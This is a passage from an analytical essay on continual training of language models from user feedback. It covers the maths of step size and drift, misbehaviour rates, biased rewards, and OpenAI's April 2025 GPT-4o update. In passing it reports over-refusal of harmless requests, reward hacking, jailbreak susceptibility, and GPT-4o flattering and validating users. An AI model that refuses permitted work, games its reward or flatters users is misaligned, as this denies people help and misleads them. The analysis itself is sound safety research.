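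Vₙ₊₁ = (1 − ημ)²Vₙ + η²σ² + q

The variance settles where Vₙ₊₁ = Vₙ, which for small ημ gives

V ≈ ησ²/2μ + q/2ημ

The error is smallest at a step size of η = √q/σ, where noise and drift contribute equally and the total is σ√q/μ. The curvature μ affects the error but not the best step size.

Suppose μ = 1 and σ = 10, so the noise in one update is ten times the pull on a parameter one unit from its target. Suppose also that the target moves by 0.01 per update (Δ = 0.01 for the steady drift and √q = 0.01 for the random walk).

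For the random walk, the best step is 0.01/10 = 0.001 and the squared error is 0.10, so the parameter is typically 0.3 from its target. For the steady drift, the best step is the cube root of 0.000004, or about 0.016. The noise then contributes 0.79 and the lag 0.40, so the squared error is about 1.2 and the parameter is typically 1.1 from its target. The target's movements are the same size in both cases, but the squared error under steady drift is 12 times as large.

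The difference comes from how far the target moves while the model averages out noise. With a step of 0.001, the model averages over roughly 1,000 updates. In that time a random walk typically carries the target 0.3 units away, and a steady drift carries it 10 units.

A developer who misjudges the kind of drift can pay heavily, as these squared errors for the same illustration show:

| Step size | Random walk | Steady drift |
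|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (best for the random walk) | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.016 (best for steady drift) | 0.80 | 1.2 |

A step that is too large for a random walk multiplies the error by eight, while a step that is too small for a steady drift multiplies it by more than 80. A real target probably moves in both ways. For example, users' moods and projects may fluctuate from day to day while a new programming framework spreads steadily for a year. If a developer cannot tell how much of the movement is steady, the larger step is safer.

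Published formulas for the best step have the same form as the one for steady drift but different constants. The exact calculation has 4Δ², whereas Cutler and colleagues have 2Δ² and Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, have 8Δ². Relative to the noise term, the two published formulas therefore give drift half and twice the exact calculation's weight, respectively. Both teams minimise an upper bound so that their results hold for every loss and every pattern of drift within their assumptions, and the inequalities in their proofs overstate noise and drift by different factors.

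The choice of constant hardly matters. In the illustration, the three formulas give steps of 0.013, 0.016 and 0.020, and the exact squared error at the smallest or largest step is only about 5% above the minimum. The bounds are loose, even though the steps they recommend are close to optimal. At a step of 0.013, the bound of Cutler and colleagues guarantees a squared error below 3.8, while the actual value is about 1.3 for the steady drift and 0.6 for the random walk.

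### Momentum

Developers often change the update rule as well as its step size. The most common addition is momentum, which repeats part of the previous movement:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − ηgₙ + β(θₙ − θₙ₋₁)

Here β is between 0 and 1, and 0.9 is a standard choice. A gradient moves the parameters by η when it arrives, by βη at the next update, by β²η at the one after, and so on, for a total of η/(1−β), which is ten times its immediate effect when β = 0.9.

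Sahu and colleagues argue that momentum is harmful when the target moves. Momentum keeps applying old gradients, which point to where the target used to be, so after the target turns, the model continues for a while in the old direction. They prove an upper bound in which the noise term is σ²η/(μ(1−β)), which at β = 0.9 is ten times its value without momentum. Momentum does not reduce the drift term in this bound.

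They also prove a lower bound on how long training with momentum takes to respond to a sudden change. They let the target jump back and forth between two points and show that the model needs at least some multiple of (L/μ)/(1−β) updates after each jump to close half the gap. If the jumps come faster than that, the model never catches up. The delay, which they describe as unavoidable, comes from the update rule, so it occurs even if the jump is detected immediately.

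However, the result assumes that η is at most a constant times (1−β)²/L, so at β = 0.9 the largest allowed step is a hundredth of what it would be without momentum. Sahu and colleagues derive a response time of about (1−β)/(ημ) updates, which gets shorter as β rises if η is fixed. It gets longer in their theorem only because the cap on η shrinks faster than 1−β. They concede that their stability condition can be conservative, and they exceed it in their experiments.

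Earlier work suggests that momentum mostly acts like a larger step size. Yuan and colleagues prove for a fixed target that, when steps are small and β is not too close to 1, momentum with step η follows almost the same path as the plain rule with step η/(1−β), from the first update onwards. They found the same equivalence in simulations with neural networks. Madden and colleagues calculate that, for a steadily moving parabola without noise, the lag with momentum is exactly (1−β)Δ/(ημ), which is the plain lag at a step of η/(1−β). At the same nominal step, momentum therefore reduces steady lag but adds noise.

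The results of Sahu and colleagues fit this reading better than the one they give. They tracked a target in 100 dimensions for 5,000 updates, moving it by 0.01 each time, and averaged 20 runs. With a step of 0.1, β = 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.8 per parameter, the squared error was 4.3 for the plain rule and 40.7 with momentum. But they used the same nominal step for both methods, which made the effective step ten times larger with momentum. When they cut the nominal step with momentum to 0.01, making the effective step 0.1, the error fell to 3.9, slightly below the plain rule's.

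The noise formula predicts these numbers closely. For 100 parameters it gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.8/2 = 4 at an effective step of 0.1 and 40 at an effective step of 1, so the tenfold increase in error is almost entirely due to noise. Momentum reduced the error in the runs where lag mattered most. With a step of 0.01, β = 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.1, the error fell from 1.04 to 0.34.

Sahu and colleagues describe the target's movement as a random walk, for which the formula predicts an error of about 0.055 in that last setting without momentum. But they report 1.04, which is what a steady drift of 0.01 would give. In a second set of runs, with movements drawn from a distribution with more extreme values, the error was 0.056, as expected for a random walk. In those runs the plain rule beat momentum at every setting, because the step of 0.01 was already larger than optimal and momentum enlarged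 it further.

The equivalence fails when steps are large or the shape of the loss changes quickly. Madden and colleagues construct a loss whose minimum stays fixed while its steep and gentle directions swap at every update. The plain rule with a step of 1/L reaches the minimum in two updates. Momentum with its usual settings diverges if the steep direction is at least six times as curved as the gentle one, although a smaller step restores stability. A language model's loss is likely to curve far more in some directions than in others, so a developer who uses momentum has reason to keep the step well below the stability limit.

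Most language models are trained with Adam, which uses a form of momentum and divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. *Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) compared Adam with the plain rule on least squares and three harder problems, including a small neural network. The plain rule tracked better when drift dominated, and Adam did better when noise dominated. This mildly favours Adam for a loop with noisy feedback and a slow target, where noise dominates. The paper's theory supports the comparison only loosely, because its upper bound on Adam's error contains a term that remains even when there is no noise and no drift. A large upper bound does not show that the actual error is large.

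### How much better could any rule do?

For a random walk with Gaussian noise, the best rule of any kind is the Kalman filter, a standard method in control engineering for tracking something that moves unpredictably.

Dividing a measured gradient by μ and subtracting the result from the parameter gives a noisy reading of the target's position, with variance σ²/μ². The filter keeps a current estimate of the position, together with P, the variance of that estimate's error just before the next reading. When the reading arrives, the filter moves its estimate a fraction K of the way towards it:

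K = P/(P + σ²/μ²)

If the estimate is uncertain compared with the reading, K is close to 1 and the filter mostly trusts the reading. If the estimate is already good, K is small. The reading reduces the variance from P to (1 − K)P, and the target's next movement adds q. The variance settles when the reduction equals the addition:

KP = q

If q is small compared with σ²/μ², the solution is P ≈ σ√q/μ and K ≈ μ√q/σ.

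Moving a fraction K of the way towards the reading is an ordinary gradient update with step size K/μ. This step size is √q/σ, the best constant step found above, and P equals the minimum error found there. In the illustration, both methods have a squared error of 0.10, with a negligible difference between them.

Under these assumptions, the filter's estimate is the average of the target's possible positions, weighted by their probability given every reading so far. No other estimate has a smaller expected squared error, so longer memory or more complex averaging would not help.

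The filter differs from a constant step only at the beginning. If it starts with no information about the target's position, its gain is close to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as in the Robbins-Monro schedule. The gain levels off near its final value, after roughly 1,000 updates in the illustration. A developer can imitate this with a step size that decays towards the best constant value instead of towards zero.

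Real loops differ from this ideal in two ways. First, the noise may not be Gaussian, in which case a rule that treats unusual readings differently might beat the Kalman filter, though averages over thousands of keypresses are likely to be close to Gaussian. Second, a language model has billions of parameters, which may drift at different speeds and receive feedback of different quality, so no single step size suits them all. The full Kalman filter would find the right gain for every direction, but it has to store a variance or covariance for each pair of parameters, which is about 10¹⁸ numbers for a model with a billion parameters.

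Steady drift is different, because past readings then help predict where the target will go next. If the target moved in a straight line at constant speed, a developer could fit a line to all the past readings and extrapolate, which would remove the lag. The variance of the fitted position is about 4σ²/(μ²n), which in the illustration is 0.04 after 10,000 updates, compared with 1.2 for the best constant step. But if the target turns, the fitted line continues in the old direction, and the error can exceed any that the constant step would have produced.

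A developer who knows only that the target moves by at most Δ per update needs a rule that works even in the worst case. A minimax lower bound gives the smallest error that any rule in a given class can guarantee on the hardest sequence of targets. The following example shows how noise creates such a limit.

With μ = 1, σ = 10 and Δ = 0.01 as before, suppose the target starts from a known point. A coin toss determines whether it moves left or right for 100 updates, and it returns over the next 100. The cycle then repeats with a new toss. Suppose also that the developer knows this timetable and lacks only the result of each toss. When the target is furthest out, one unit from the start, the best possible guess of its direction from the 100 noisy readings so far is wrong 28% of the time. By the time the evidence improves, the target is already returning. Averaged over the whole cycle, even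 the best rule has a squared error of about 0.25.

Therefore, no rule can guarantee a squared error below 0.25 against every target that moves by at most 0.01 per update. The plain rule with its best constant step guarantees about 1.2, since a steady drift is its worst case. A more complicated rule could reduce this by at most a factor of five. For other values of drift and noise, both numbers scale as (Δσ²/μ²)^(2/3), as long as the best step stays small.

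Sahu and colleagues prove a lower bound by a related construction. They divide time into blocks and choose one of two losses for each, so close together that a learner using noisy gradients cannot reliably distinguish them before the block ends. Their bound is on dynamic regret, the total extra loss compared with staying exactly on the target throughout. If the drift is evenly spread and there is no momentum, it corresponds to a squared distance of the same order, (Δσ²/μ²)^(2/3). They prove it only for rules with a constant step below their cap, whereas the coin argument covers every rule. Even without noise, a learner that sees only one gradient per update needs time to find a new minimum, which limits how closely it can follow the target. Madden and colleagues prove a lower bound for that case and describe a method that comes within a fixed factor of it by working on one version of the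 loss for several updates before moving to the next.

Sahu and colleagues call the noise and drift terms irreducible, which is true for a given constant step. More broadly, how far the error can be reduced depends on how much information each update provides, how much the target drifts and how much is known about the way it moves. A developer who can predict part of the movement, such as a scheduled release of a new library, can remove that part of the lag.

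More feedback per update also helps, but with diminishing returns. If the developer readjusts the step size to suit the amount of feedback, halving the typical distance from the target takes eight times as much feedback per update under a steady drift and 16 times as much under a random walk.

Updating more often does not by itself help a model track its target more closely. If a company splits the same daily feedback into twice as many updates, the target moves half as far between them, but each gradient has twice the variance. The product Δσ² stays the same, as does qσ² for a random walk, so the smallest achievable error does not change. In the low drift-to-noise regime, a loop that releases a checkpoint every two hours therefore follows its users no more closely than one that releases a checkpoint every day, if both learn from the same feedback and each uses its best step size. The faster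 loop still delivers each correction to users sooner and collects a larger share of its feedback on the latest version of the model.

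## From parameter error to a rate of misbehaviour

To convert the distances calculated so far into a misbehaviour rate, a developer needs to know how strongly the rate depends on the parameters. The developer also has to separate the effect of training from a source of randomness that exists even in a frozen model.

### Randomness between responses and between checkpoints

A language model picks its words at random, so the same checkpoint can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not always get the same label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Even at temperature zero, where the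 model always picks the most probable word, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent labelling by the model that judged the responses.

Rare failures also occur in frozen models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single answer to each request, built from the most probable words, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B the two figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

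Continual updating adds differences between checkpoints. If a developer tests each checkpoint on n independent responses, the measured rate varies from checkpoint to checkpoint with a variance of

(variance of the true rate p) + (average of p(1 − p))/n

Larger tests shrink only the second term. In small tests, the second term can easily exceed the first, and random variation then looks like a change in the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked chatbots to score the reliability of an ethnonationalist pseudo-scientific statement. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs on one date and 3 of 20 on the next, which the paper describes as a decay of refusal. But if the true refusal rate was 22.5% both times, a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time.

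### How parameter variance becomes behavioural variance

Close to the target, small parameter errors change the rate roughly in proportion:

p ≈ p\* + s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + …

Here p\* is the rate at the target, xᵢ is the error in parameter i, and the sensitivity sᵢ is the change in the rate per unit of that error. This is a first-order expansion, because it ignores squares and products of the errors. If the errors are independent, with variances V₁, V₂ and so on, then

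variance of p ≈ s₁²V₁ + s₂²V₂ + …

If a behaviour is not sensitive to a parameter, even a large error in that parameter contributes nothing to misbehaviour. Many of a language model's parameters probably have little effect on any one behaviour. The total distance from the target, which the tracking bounds limit, is therefore a poor guide to misbehaviour.

Some training methods rely on these differences in sensitivity. In *elastic weight consolidation*, the developer penalises changes to each parameter in proportion to its Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's performance on an earlier task depends on that parameter. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety training as the earlier task. Elastic weight consolidation and the other methods tested for preserving old skills left models less vulnerable to harmful requests than ordinary fine-tuning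 did.

The noise floor, ησ²/2μ, is high in directions where the restoring rate μ is low compared with the noise. If users' reactions hardly depend on a direction, little pulls the model back along it, and noise from other training can move the model a long way. This drift is harmless if the direction has no effect on behaviour, but harmful if it affects something users seldom notice, such as whether generated code checks its inputs for malicious commands.

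### The average rate of a rare behaviour

The first-order expansion works badly for rare behaviours, because a rate of 0.1% can triple but cannot fall by the same amount. The log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), work better. For a rare behaviour the rate p is close to eᶻ, so adding 0.7 to z about doubles the rate and subtracting 0.7 about halves it.

Suppose the log-odds vary between checkpoints along a bell curve with variance V, and let p₀ be the rate at the centre of the curve. A doubling adds more than a halving takes away, so the average rate is higher than p₀:

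average rate ≈ p₀ × exp(V/2)

Suppose, for example, that one unit of parameter error changes the log-odds by one. With the best step size for the random-walk target of the previous section, V is 0.1. The average rate is then 5% above p₀, and one checkpoint in twenty has a rate more than 1.7 times p₀.

A lag also moves the centre of the distribution. In the steady-drift illustration, the variance was 0.79 and the lag 0.63. If the lag points towards misbehaviour, the average rate is exp(0.79/2 + 0.63), or about 2.8 times the rate at the target. If it points away, the average is about 0.8 times the target rate, but one checkpoint in twenty still has a rate more than 2.3 times the target rate.

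These multiples depend steeply on the assumed sensitivity. If one unit of error changed the log-odds by two, the variance would quadruple and the lag would double. The average rate would then be about 17 times the target rate with an unfavourable lag and 1.4 times with a favourable one.

Noise can raise the overall rate of misbehaviour even when that rate is steady. Suppose the model misbehaves occasionally on each of many inputs, and the log-odds for each input fluctuate independently. At any checkpoint the rate is higher than usual on some inputs and lower on others, so the overall rate hardly moves. But each input's average rate is exp(V/2) times its central rate, so the overall rate is permanently higher by that factor than it would be without the fluctuations.

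The formula holds only while misbehaviour is rare. At a central rate of 50%, upward and downward fluctuations cancel, and noise lowers the average rate when the central rate is above 50%.

The bell curve may also be wrong in the extremes, where the worst checkpoints are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a similar assumption unreliable for differences between prompts. They estimated how likely each prompt was to draw out dangerous information, took logarithms twice, fitted a bell curve and forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 new prompts. The forecast was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% when they extrapolated from only the ten riskiest prompts. If checkpoints differ in a similar way, the one-in-twenty figures above are too optimistic.

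### Why rare misbehaviour is hard to train away

The calculations so far assume a fixed restoring rate. But when only a behaviour's own low reward discourages it, the restoring rate falls as the behaviour becomes rarer.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyses policies that turn scores into probabilities as language models do. The gradient of expected reward with respect to an action's score is the action's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. If a model chooses between a good response and a bad one that earns g less reward, and gives the bad one with probability p, the gradient for the bad response is −gp(1 − p). When p is small, the correction is only about gp, because nearly all of it comes from bad responses, which the model rarely gives.

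If this pull acts directly on the log-odds, the rate after t updates is about 1/(ηgt). With ηg = 1, the rate takes about 900 updates to fall from 1% to 0.1%, and another 9,000 to reach 0.01%. At 12 updates a day, that is 75 days and then about two more years. Mei and colleagues prove that this kind of policy gradient cannot improve on 1/t by more than a constant factor, even with exact gradients.

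GRPO slows down less at first because its standard form divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. When bad answers are rare, this spread is about g√p, so the pull fades as √p, which explains the 1/t² decline that Rad and colleagues derived for perfect rewards. But this helps only while most groups contain a bad answer. With 16 answers per group and p = 0.1%, 98% of groups contain none and provide no correction, so the pull is again proportional to p.

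*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that if a model's responses to an input nearly all earn the same reward, the expected gradient for that input is close to zero. The same is true under PPO, a widely used refinement of the policy gradient. Adam does not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so these inputs still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

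Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) observed the slowdown in a toy experiment, reported in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to avoid a list of mostly swear words when it continued one phrase. The continuations were at most two tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so they could calculate the exact probability of a bad output. With standard reinforcement learning, this probability fell quickly at first and then hardly any further. When they added a second model that learned to find bad outputs and trained the first model against those outputs, the probability kept falling to a much lower level. Average reward was nearly identical with all the methods, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the difference.

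### A constant push and noise from other training

In a live loop, other forces act on the same parameters. Suppose something pushes the log-odds of the bad response upwards by a constant u. The rate stops falling when the pull equals the push:

gp = u, so p = u/g

With a reward gap of 1 and a push of 0.001, the model misbehaves 0.1% of the time indefinitely, even without noise. A smaller step size does not change this rate, because it scales the push and the pull equally.

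Feedback bias can supply such a push, and so can harmless training on something else. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of ordinary instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, with the safety-related questions removed. Both collections made both models much more willing to fulfil harmful requests. Harmfulness rose much less when they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that most of the push came from the new content. Alssum and colleagues also found that training on school mathematics, sentiment classification or code weakened safety. None of this fine-tuning rewarded refusing, so the experiments measure the push with no opposing pull towards safety.

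Updates for other tasks also add noise. The behaviour's own feedback is a smaller problem, because it moves the log-odds appreciably only when the model misbehaves. The variance of that noise is proportional to p, like the pull, so the resulting floor does not depend on p. Noise that arrives through parameters shared with other tasks does not shrink in this way. If its variance per update is σ², replacing μ with gp in the noise-floor formula gives

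V ≈ ησ²/(2gp)

The rarer the behaviour, the larger the variance of its log-odds. The table shows this for ηg = 1 and unrelated training that typically shifts the log-odds by 0.01 per update.

| Central rate p | Variance of log-odds V | Typical variation in p | Updates to recover from a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | ±7% of p | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | ±22% of p | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | ±71% of p (rough) | 10,000 |
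| 0.001% | 5 | formula fails | formula fails |

The formula assumes that the pull is proportional to the distance from the centre, but the pull is actually multiplied by 2.7 for every unit that the log-odds rise. The approximation is therefore good only when V is well below 1. In the last row, the pull is so weak that the log-odds vary by several units, and most checkpoints hardly ever misbehave while a few misbehave much more than average.

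In the long run the log-odds neither rise nor fall on average, so the average of gp must equal u. The average rate is therefore still u/g, whatever the amount of noise. The factor of exp(V/2) also applies, but noise moves the centre down because the pull is stronger above the centre than below it, and for small V this shift cancels the factor.

The factor applies in full when something other than the penalty for misbehaviour holds the parameter in place. For example, users' reactions to the length of suggestions might fix a parameter that also affects security. If only the penalty holds the parameter, noise makes the rate more uneven without raising its average. When the formula gives V = 1, half of checkpoints have a rate below 69% of the average and one in twenty has a rate above three times the average. With a push of 0.001 and ηg = 1, recovery takes about 1,000 updates, so at 12 updates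 a day a high rate could last for months.

### Variation between training runs

A developer cannot rerun a live product with the same users, but researchers can train several copies of a model on the same data with different random seeds. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies for each combination of model and dataset, and measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through the Dolly dataset, harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

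That range is 0.52 in log-odds. Five draws from a bell curve typically span about 2.3 standard deviations, so V is about 0.05. This is a rough conversion, not a figure from the paper. Part of V is randomness between responses, because each score comes from a limited number of answers. The same V in a rare behaviour would raise its average rate by less than 3%. But the behaviour measured here was common, and each copy stopped after at most five passes through a fixed dataset, so the result cannot be applied to a rare behaviour in a loop that never stops.

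*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) compared 150 small models on prompts designed to get around their safety training. About half of the variance in how often the prompts worked came from the choice of pretraining data, and about a third from differences between pretraining runs on the same data. The remaining fifth came from the seed of the later safety training, which set only the order of the examples. Chance therefore measurably affects safety even when every model sees the same examples.

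The outcome of an attempted correction can vary even more. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined methods that train a model to agree with itself. The most effective method against reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) reduced the misbehaviour rate by an average of 27.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 28.6. Misbehaviour increased in roughly a fifth of the runs.

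### Successive checkpoints and released versions

Differences between seeds are a reasonable proxy for differences between checkpoints, at least on tests of capability. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying either the starting parameters or the order of the data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy varied by 1.7 percentage points over a model's final 30 checkpoints.

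An overall score can hide much larger changes on individual problems. *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) compared two late checkpoints of a model trained to write Verilog, a language for designing chips. The step size was small and the training loss was falling steadily, but the chance of a correct answer changed markedly on nearly 15% of the problems. It rose on half of these and fell on the other half. This resembles the case described above, in which fluctuations on individual inputs cancel in the total.

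The closest published measurement to a per-checkpoint misbehaviour rate comes from GitHub Copilot. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints on 19 cases chosen to catch known failures, such as duplicated code and misplaced insertions. In the two training runs that led to released models, checkpoints passed 14 to 19 of the cases, and scores fluctuated between nearby checkpoints. Scores in other experimental runs varied more and were lower on average.

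Randomness between responses could explain some of this. If every checkpoint had a 10% chance of failing each case, about one in 28 would pass 14 or fewer. However, each run also had a long, unbroken series of checkpoints that passed at least 18. Slowly changing parameters would tend to produce such a series, but it would be unlikely if the scores varied independently by chance. In the second run, one case of duplicated code failed at every checkpoint tested, so it was a persistent error rather than a fluctuation. A language model graded the suggestions to provide the reward in these runs, and both runs ended within a few thousand updates. The scores therefore do not measure the floor on misbehaviour in a loop that learns from live users.

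Comparisons of released versions cover the models people use, but developers change these models deliberately. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases and found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more often. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests about protein design. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of harmless requests, up from 32.9%. Nearly all refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same safety-policy code, so Weidener and colleagues attributed them to the route by which users reach the model, not to its parameters. A change in a filter could cause such a jump without any training.

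Other model families have changed little. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that over-refusal on ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, rose only from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, while unsafe output stayed near zero. Differences between families were larger than those between generations. This stability suggests that a developer who keeps the same safety objectives can get a similar rate from one release to the next. These studies cannot isolate the effect of a constant step size, because each family has so few versions, with months of deliberate work between them.

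To measure a noise floor of misbehaviour, a developer would have to run the same test on many consecutive checkpoints of a live loop, with enough responses from each to subtract the randomness between responses. Nobody has published such a measurement for a continually updated product, and Jackson and colleagues report no misbehaviour rate for any Tab checkpoint, so it is unknown whether the floor is negligible or large in Tab or any similar product.

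## When user feedback rewards the wrong thing

Even a model that follows its users perfectly, without noise or lag, ends up in the wrong place if their feedback is biased.

### How a bias moves the resting point

Take one parameter with a parabolic loss again, and let x be its distance from the setting the developer wants. Suppose users' reactions add the same amount b to every gradient, on top of the random error ξ:

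measured gradient = μx + b + ξ

The parameter stops moving on average where μx + b = 0, so its resting point is

x = −b/μ

Each update multiplies the whole gradient by η, so the step size does not change the point around which the parameter settles. With a smaller step, the parameter approaches that wrong point more slowly and varies less around it. Using more reactions per update reduces the noise ξ but not the bias b, as long as the extra reactions are biased in the same way.

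*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) works out one such case exactly. After k updates, the average position is a mixture of the starting point and a fixed wrong point. The starting point has weight (1 − η)ᵏ, so the step size η determines how fast that weight shrinks but does not affect where the wrong point lies.

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, prove a version for many parameters. Suppose the bias is never larger than b, the curvature is at most L, and the slope grows fast enough away from the minimum. With small steps, the long-run excess loss is then at most

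b²/2μ + ηLσ²/2μ

Only the second term depends on η. The first term equals the loss of a parabola at x = −b/μ, so no general bound can improve on it.

A bias does no lasting harm if it is a fixed fraction, less than one, of the true gradient. Both then reach zero at the same point, and the model just takes longer to get there. Random flips of a yes-or-no reward cause this kind of bias when there is no anchor.

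Other biases do more harm than their size suggests. When the pull towards the minimum is weak, b/μ is large, and if that pull is bounded, there may be no resting point. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of a loss whose slope never exceeds 1. A bias of −2 outweighs that slope everywhere, so the parameter keeps moving away from the minimum, whatever the step size.

In a language model, the anchor can provide the pull. If users' reactions give a bad response an undeserved advantage of δ, its log-odds at the optimum rise by δ/β, where β is the anchor's strength. This ratio corresponds to b/μ.

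Suppose users cannot see a certain security hole and accept insecure suggestions 27% of the time and secure ones 25% of the time. Under Cursor's example reward, the insecure version's average reward is 0.02 higher. With β = 0.01, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so a model that used to write the insecure version in 1% of these cases would write it in about 7%. Collecting a hundred times as much feedback would make the 27% estimate more precise, but the model would still write the insecure version in about 7% of cases. Without an anchor, it would eventually write only the insecure version.

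### Telling bias from noise

A developer can separate the two errors by running the loop at several step sizes or batch sizes and letting each run settle. The part of the error that shrinks is noise, and the part that stays is bias. For one parameter and a fixed target,

squared error ≈ ησ²/2μ + b²/μ²

With μ = 1, σ² = 1 and b = 0.05 (another illustration), the results are:

| Step size | Noise | Bias | Total squared error |
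|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 0.0025 | 0.00125 | 0.0025 | 0.00375 |

The developer sees only the last column, but its values lie on a straight line that can be extended to a step size of zero, where it reaches 0.0025. Two runs are enough for this, since 2 × 0.0050 − 0.0075 = 0.0025. Larger batches would work equally well.

The test needs a measure of error that does not come from users' reactions, such as expert grading or a fixed set of inputs checked against a stated rule. Average reward is highest at the biased point, so a loop with a large bias and little noise looks excellent when judged by its accept rate. If the measure is a misbehaviour rate, the part that remains also includes any misbehaviour the best available model would show, plus any effect of the anchor.

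When the target is moving, a smaller step increases the lag, so the total error may rise. The developer can instead train one copy of the model on half the feedback, keeping the same step size and timetable. This doubles the noise without changing the lag, but it doesn't separate lag from bias.

Some systematic errors look like noise because they shrink with the step size η. The small offsets caused by an asymmetric loss or by correlated feedback, for example, are proportional to η. The bias of a gradient estimate can also shrink as the batch size grows. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) gives the example of Monte Carlo estimates, whose bias is usually proportional to 1/N for N samples.

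The opposite mistake is to blame the feedback for any error that persists at a smaller step size. *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (2020) shows that, without assumptions about the loss's shape near its minima, theory guarantees only that training reaches a region whose size does not depend on the step size. Such an error could therefore come from the shape of the loss, even if the feedback is perfect.

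Finally, the test is slow. At the smallest step in the table and 12 updates a day, the recovery time is about a month, and each run needs several recovery times to settle. None of the companies discussed below reports such a test in its account.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used the same kind of feedback to train ChatGPT, though it did not retrain the model every few hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the default model, in its first year. Each update combined many changes that staff had tested separately, and ended with reinforcement learning on weighted rewards for criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers.

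The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them when they need correction. In terms of b/μ, the votes increased b and the weaker primary reward reduced μ, which both moved the resting point in the same direction. This may be why changes that looked beneficial individually did harm together.

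Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed test sets, and in an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares their reactions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the winning version, known internally as HH, gave the answers users preferred and brought them back most often.

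Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and employees set up a channel to discuss the problem. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, so it relied on good metrics over these subjective impressions.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model's reply described the idea as having potential. Complaints came quickly, and on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about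 24 hours.

Within days, OpenAI rolled the model back to a version from late March, known as GG, which was less sycophantic but still had the problem. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

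It is unclear how much the votes contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, it gave an early assessment that several changes were responsible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that internal teams concluded the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the votes.

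The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured whether users liked the model, which training had also rewarded. A bias in what users like therefore raises both the training reward and the test result.

### How strongly people reward agreement

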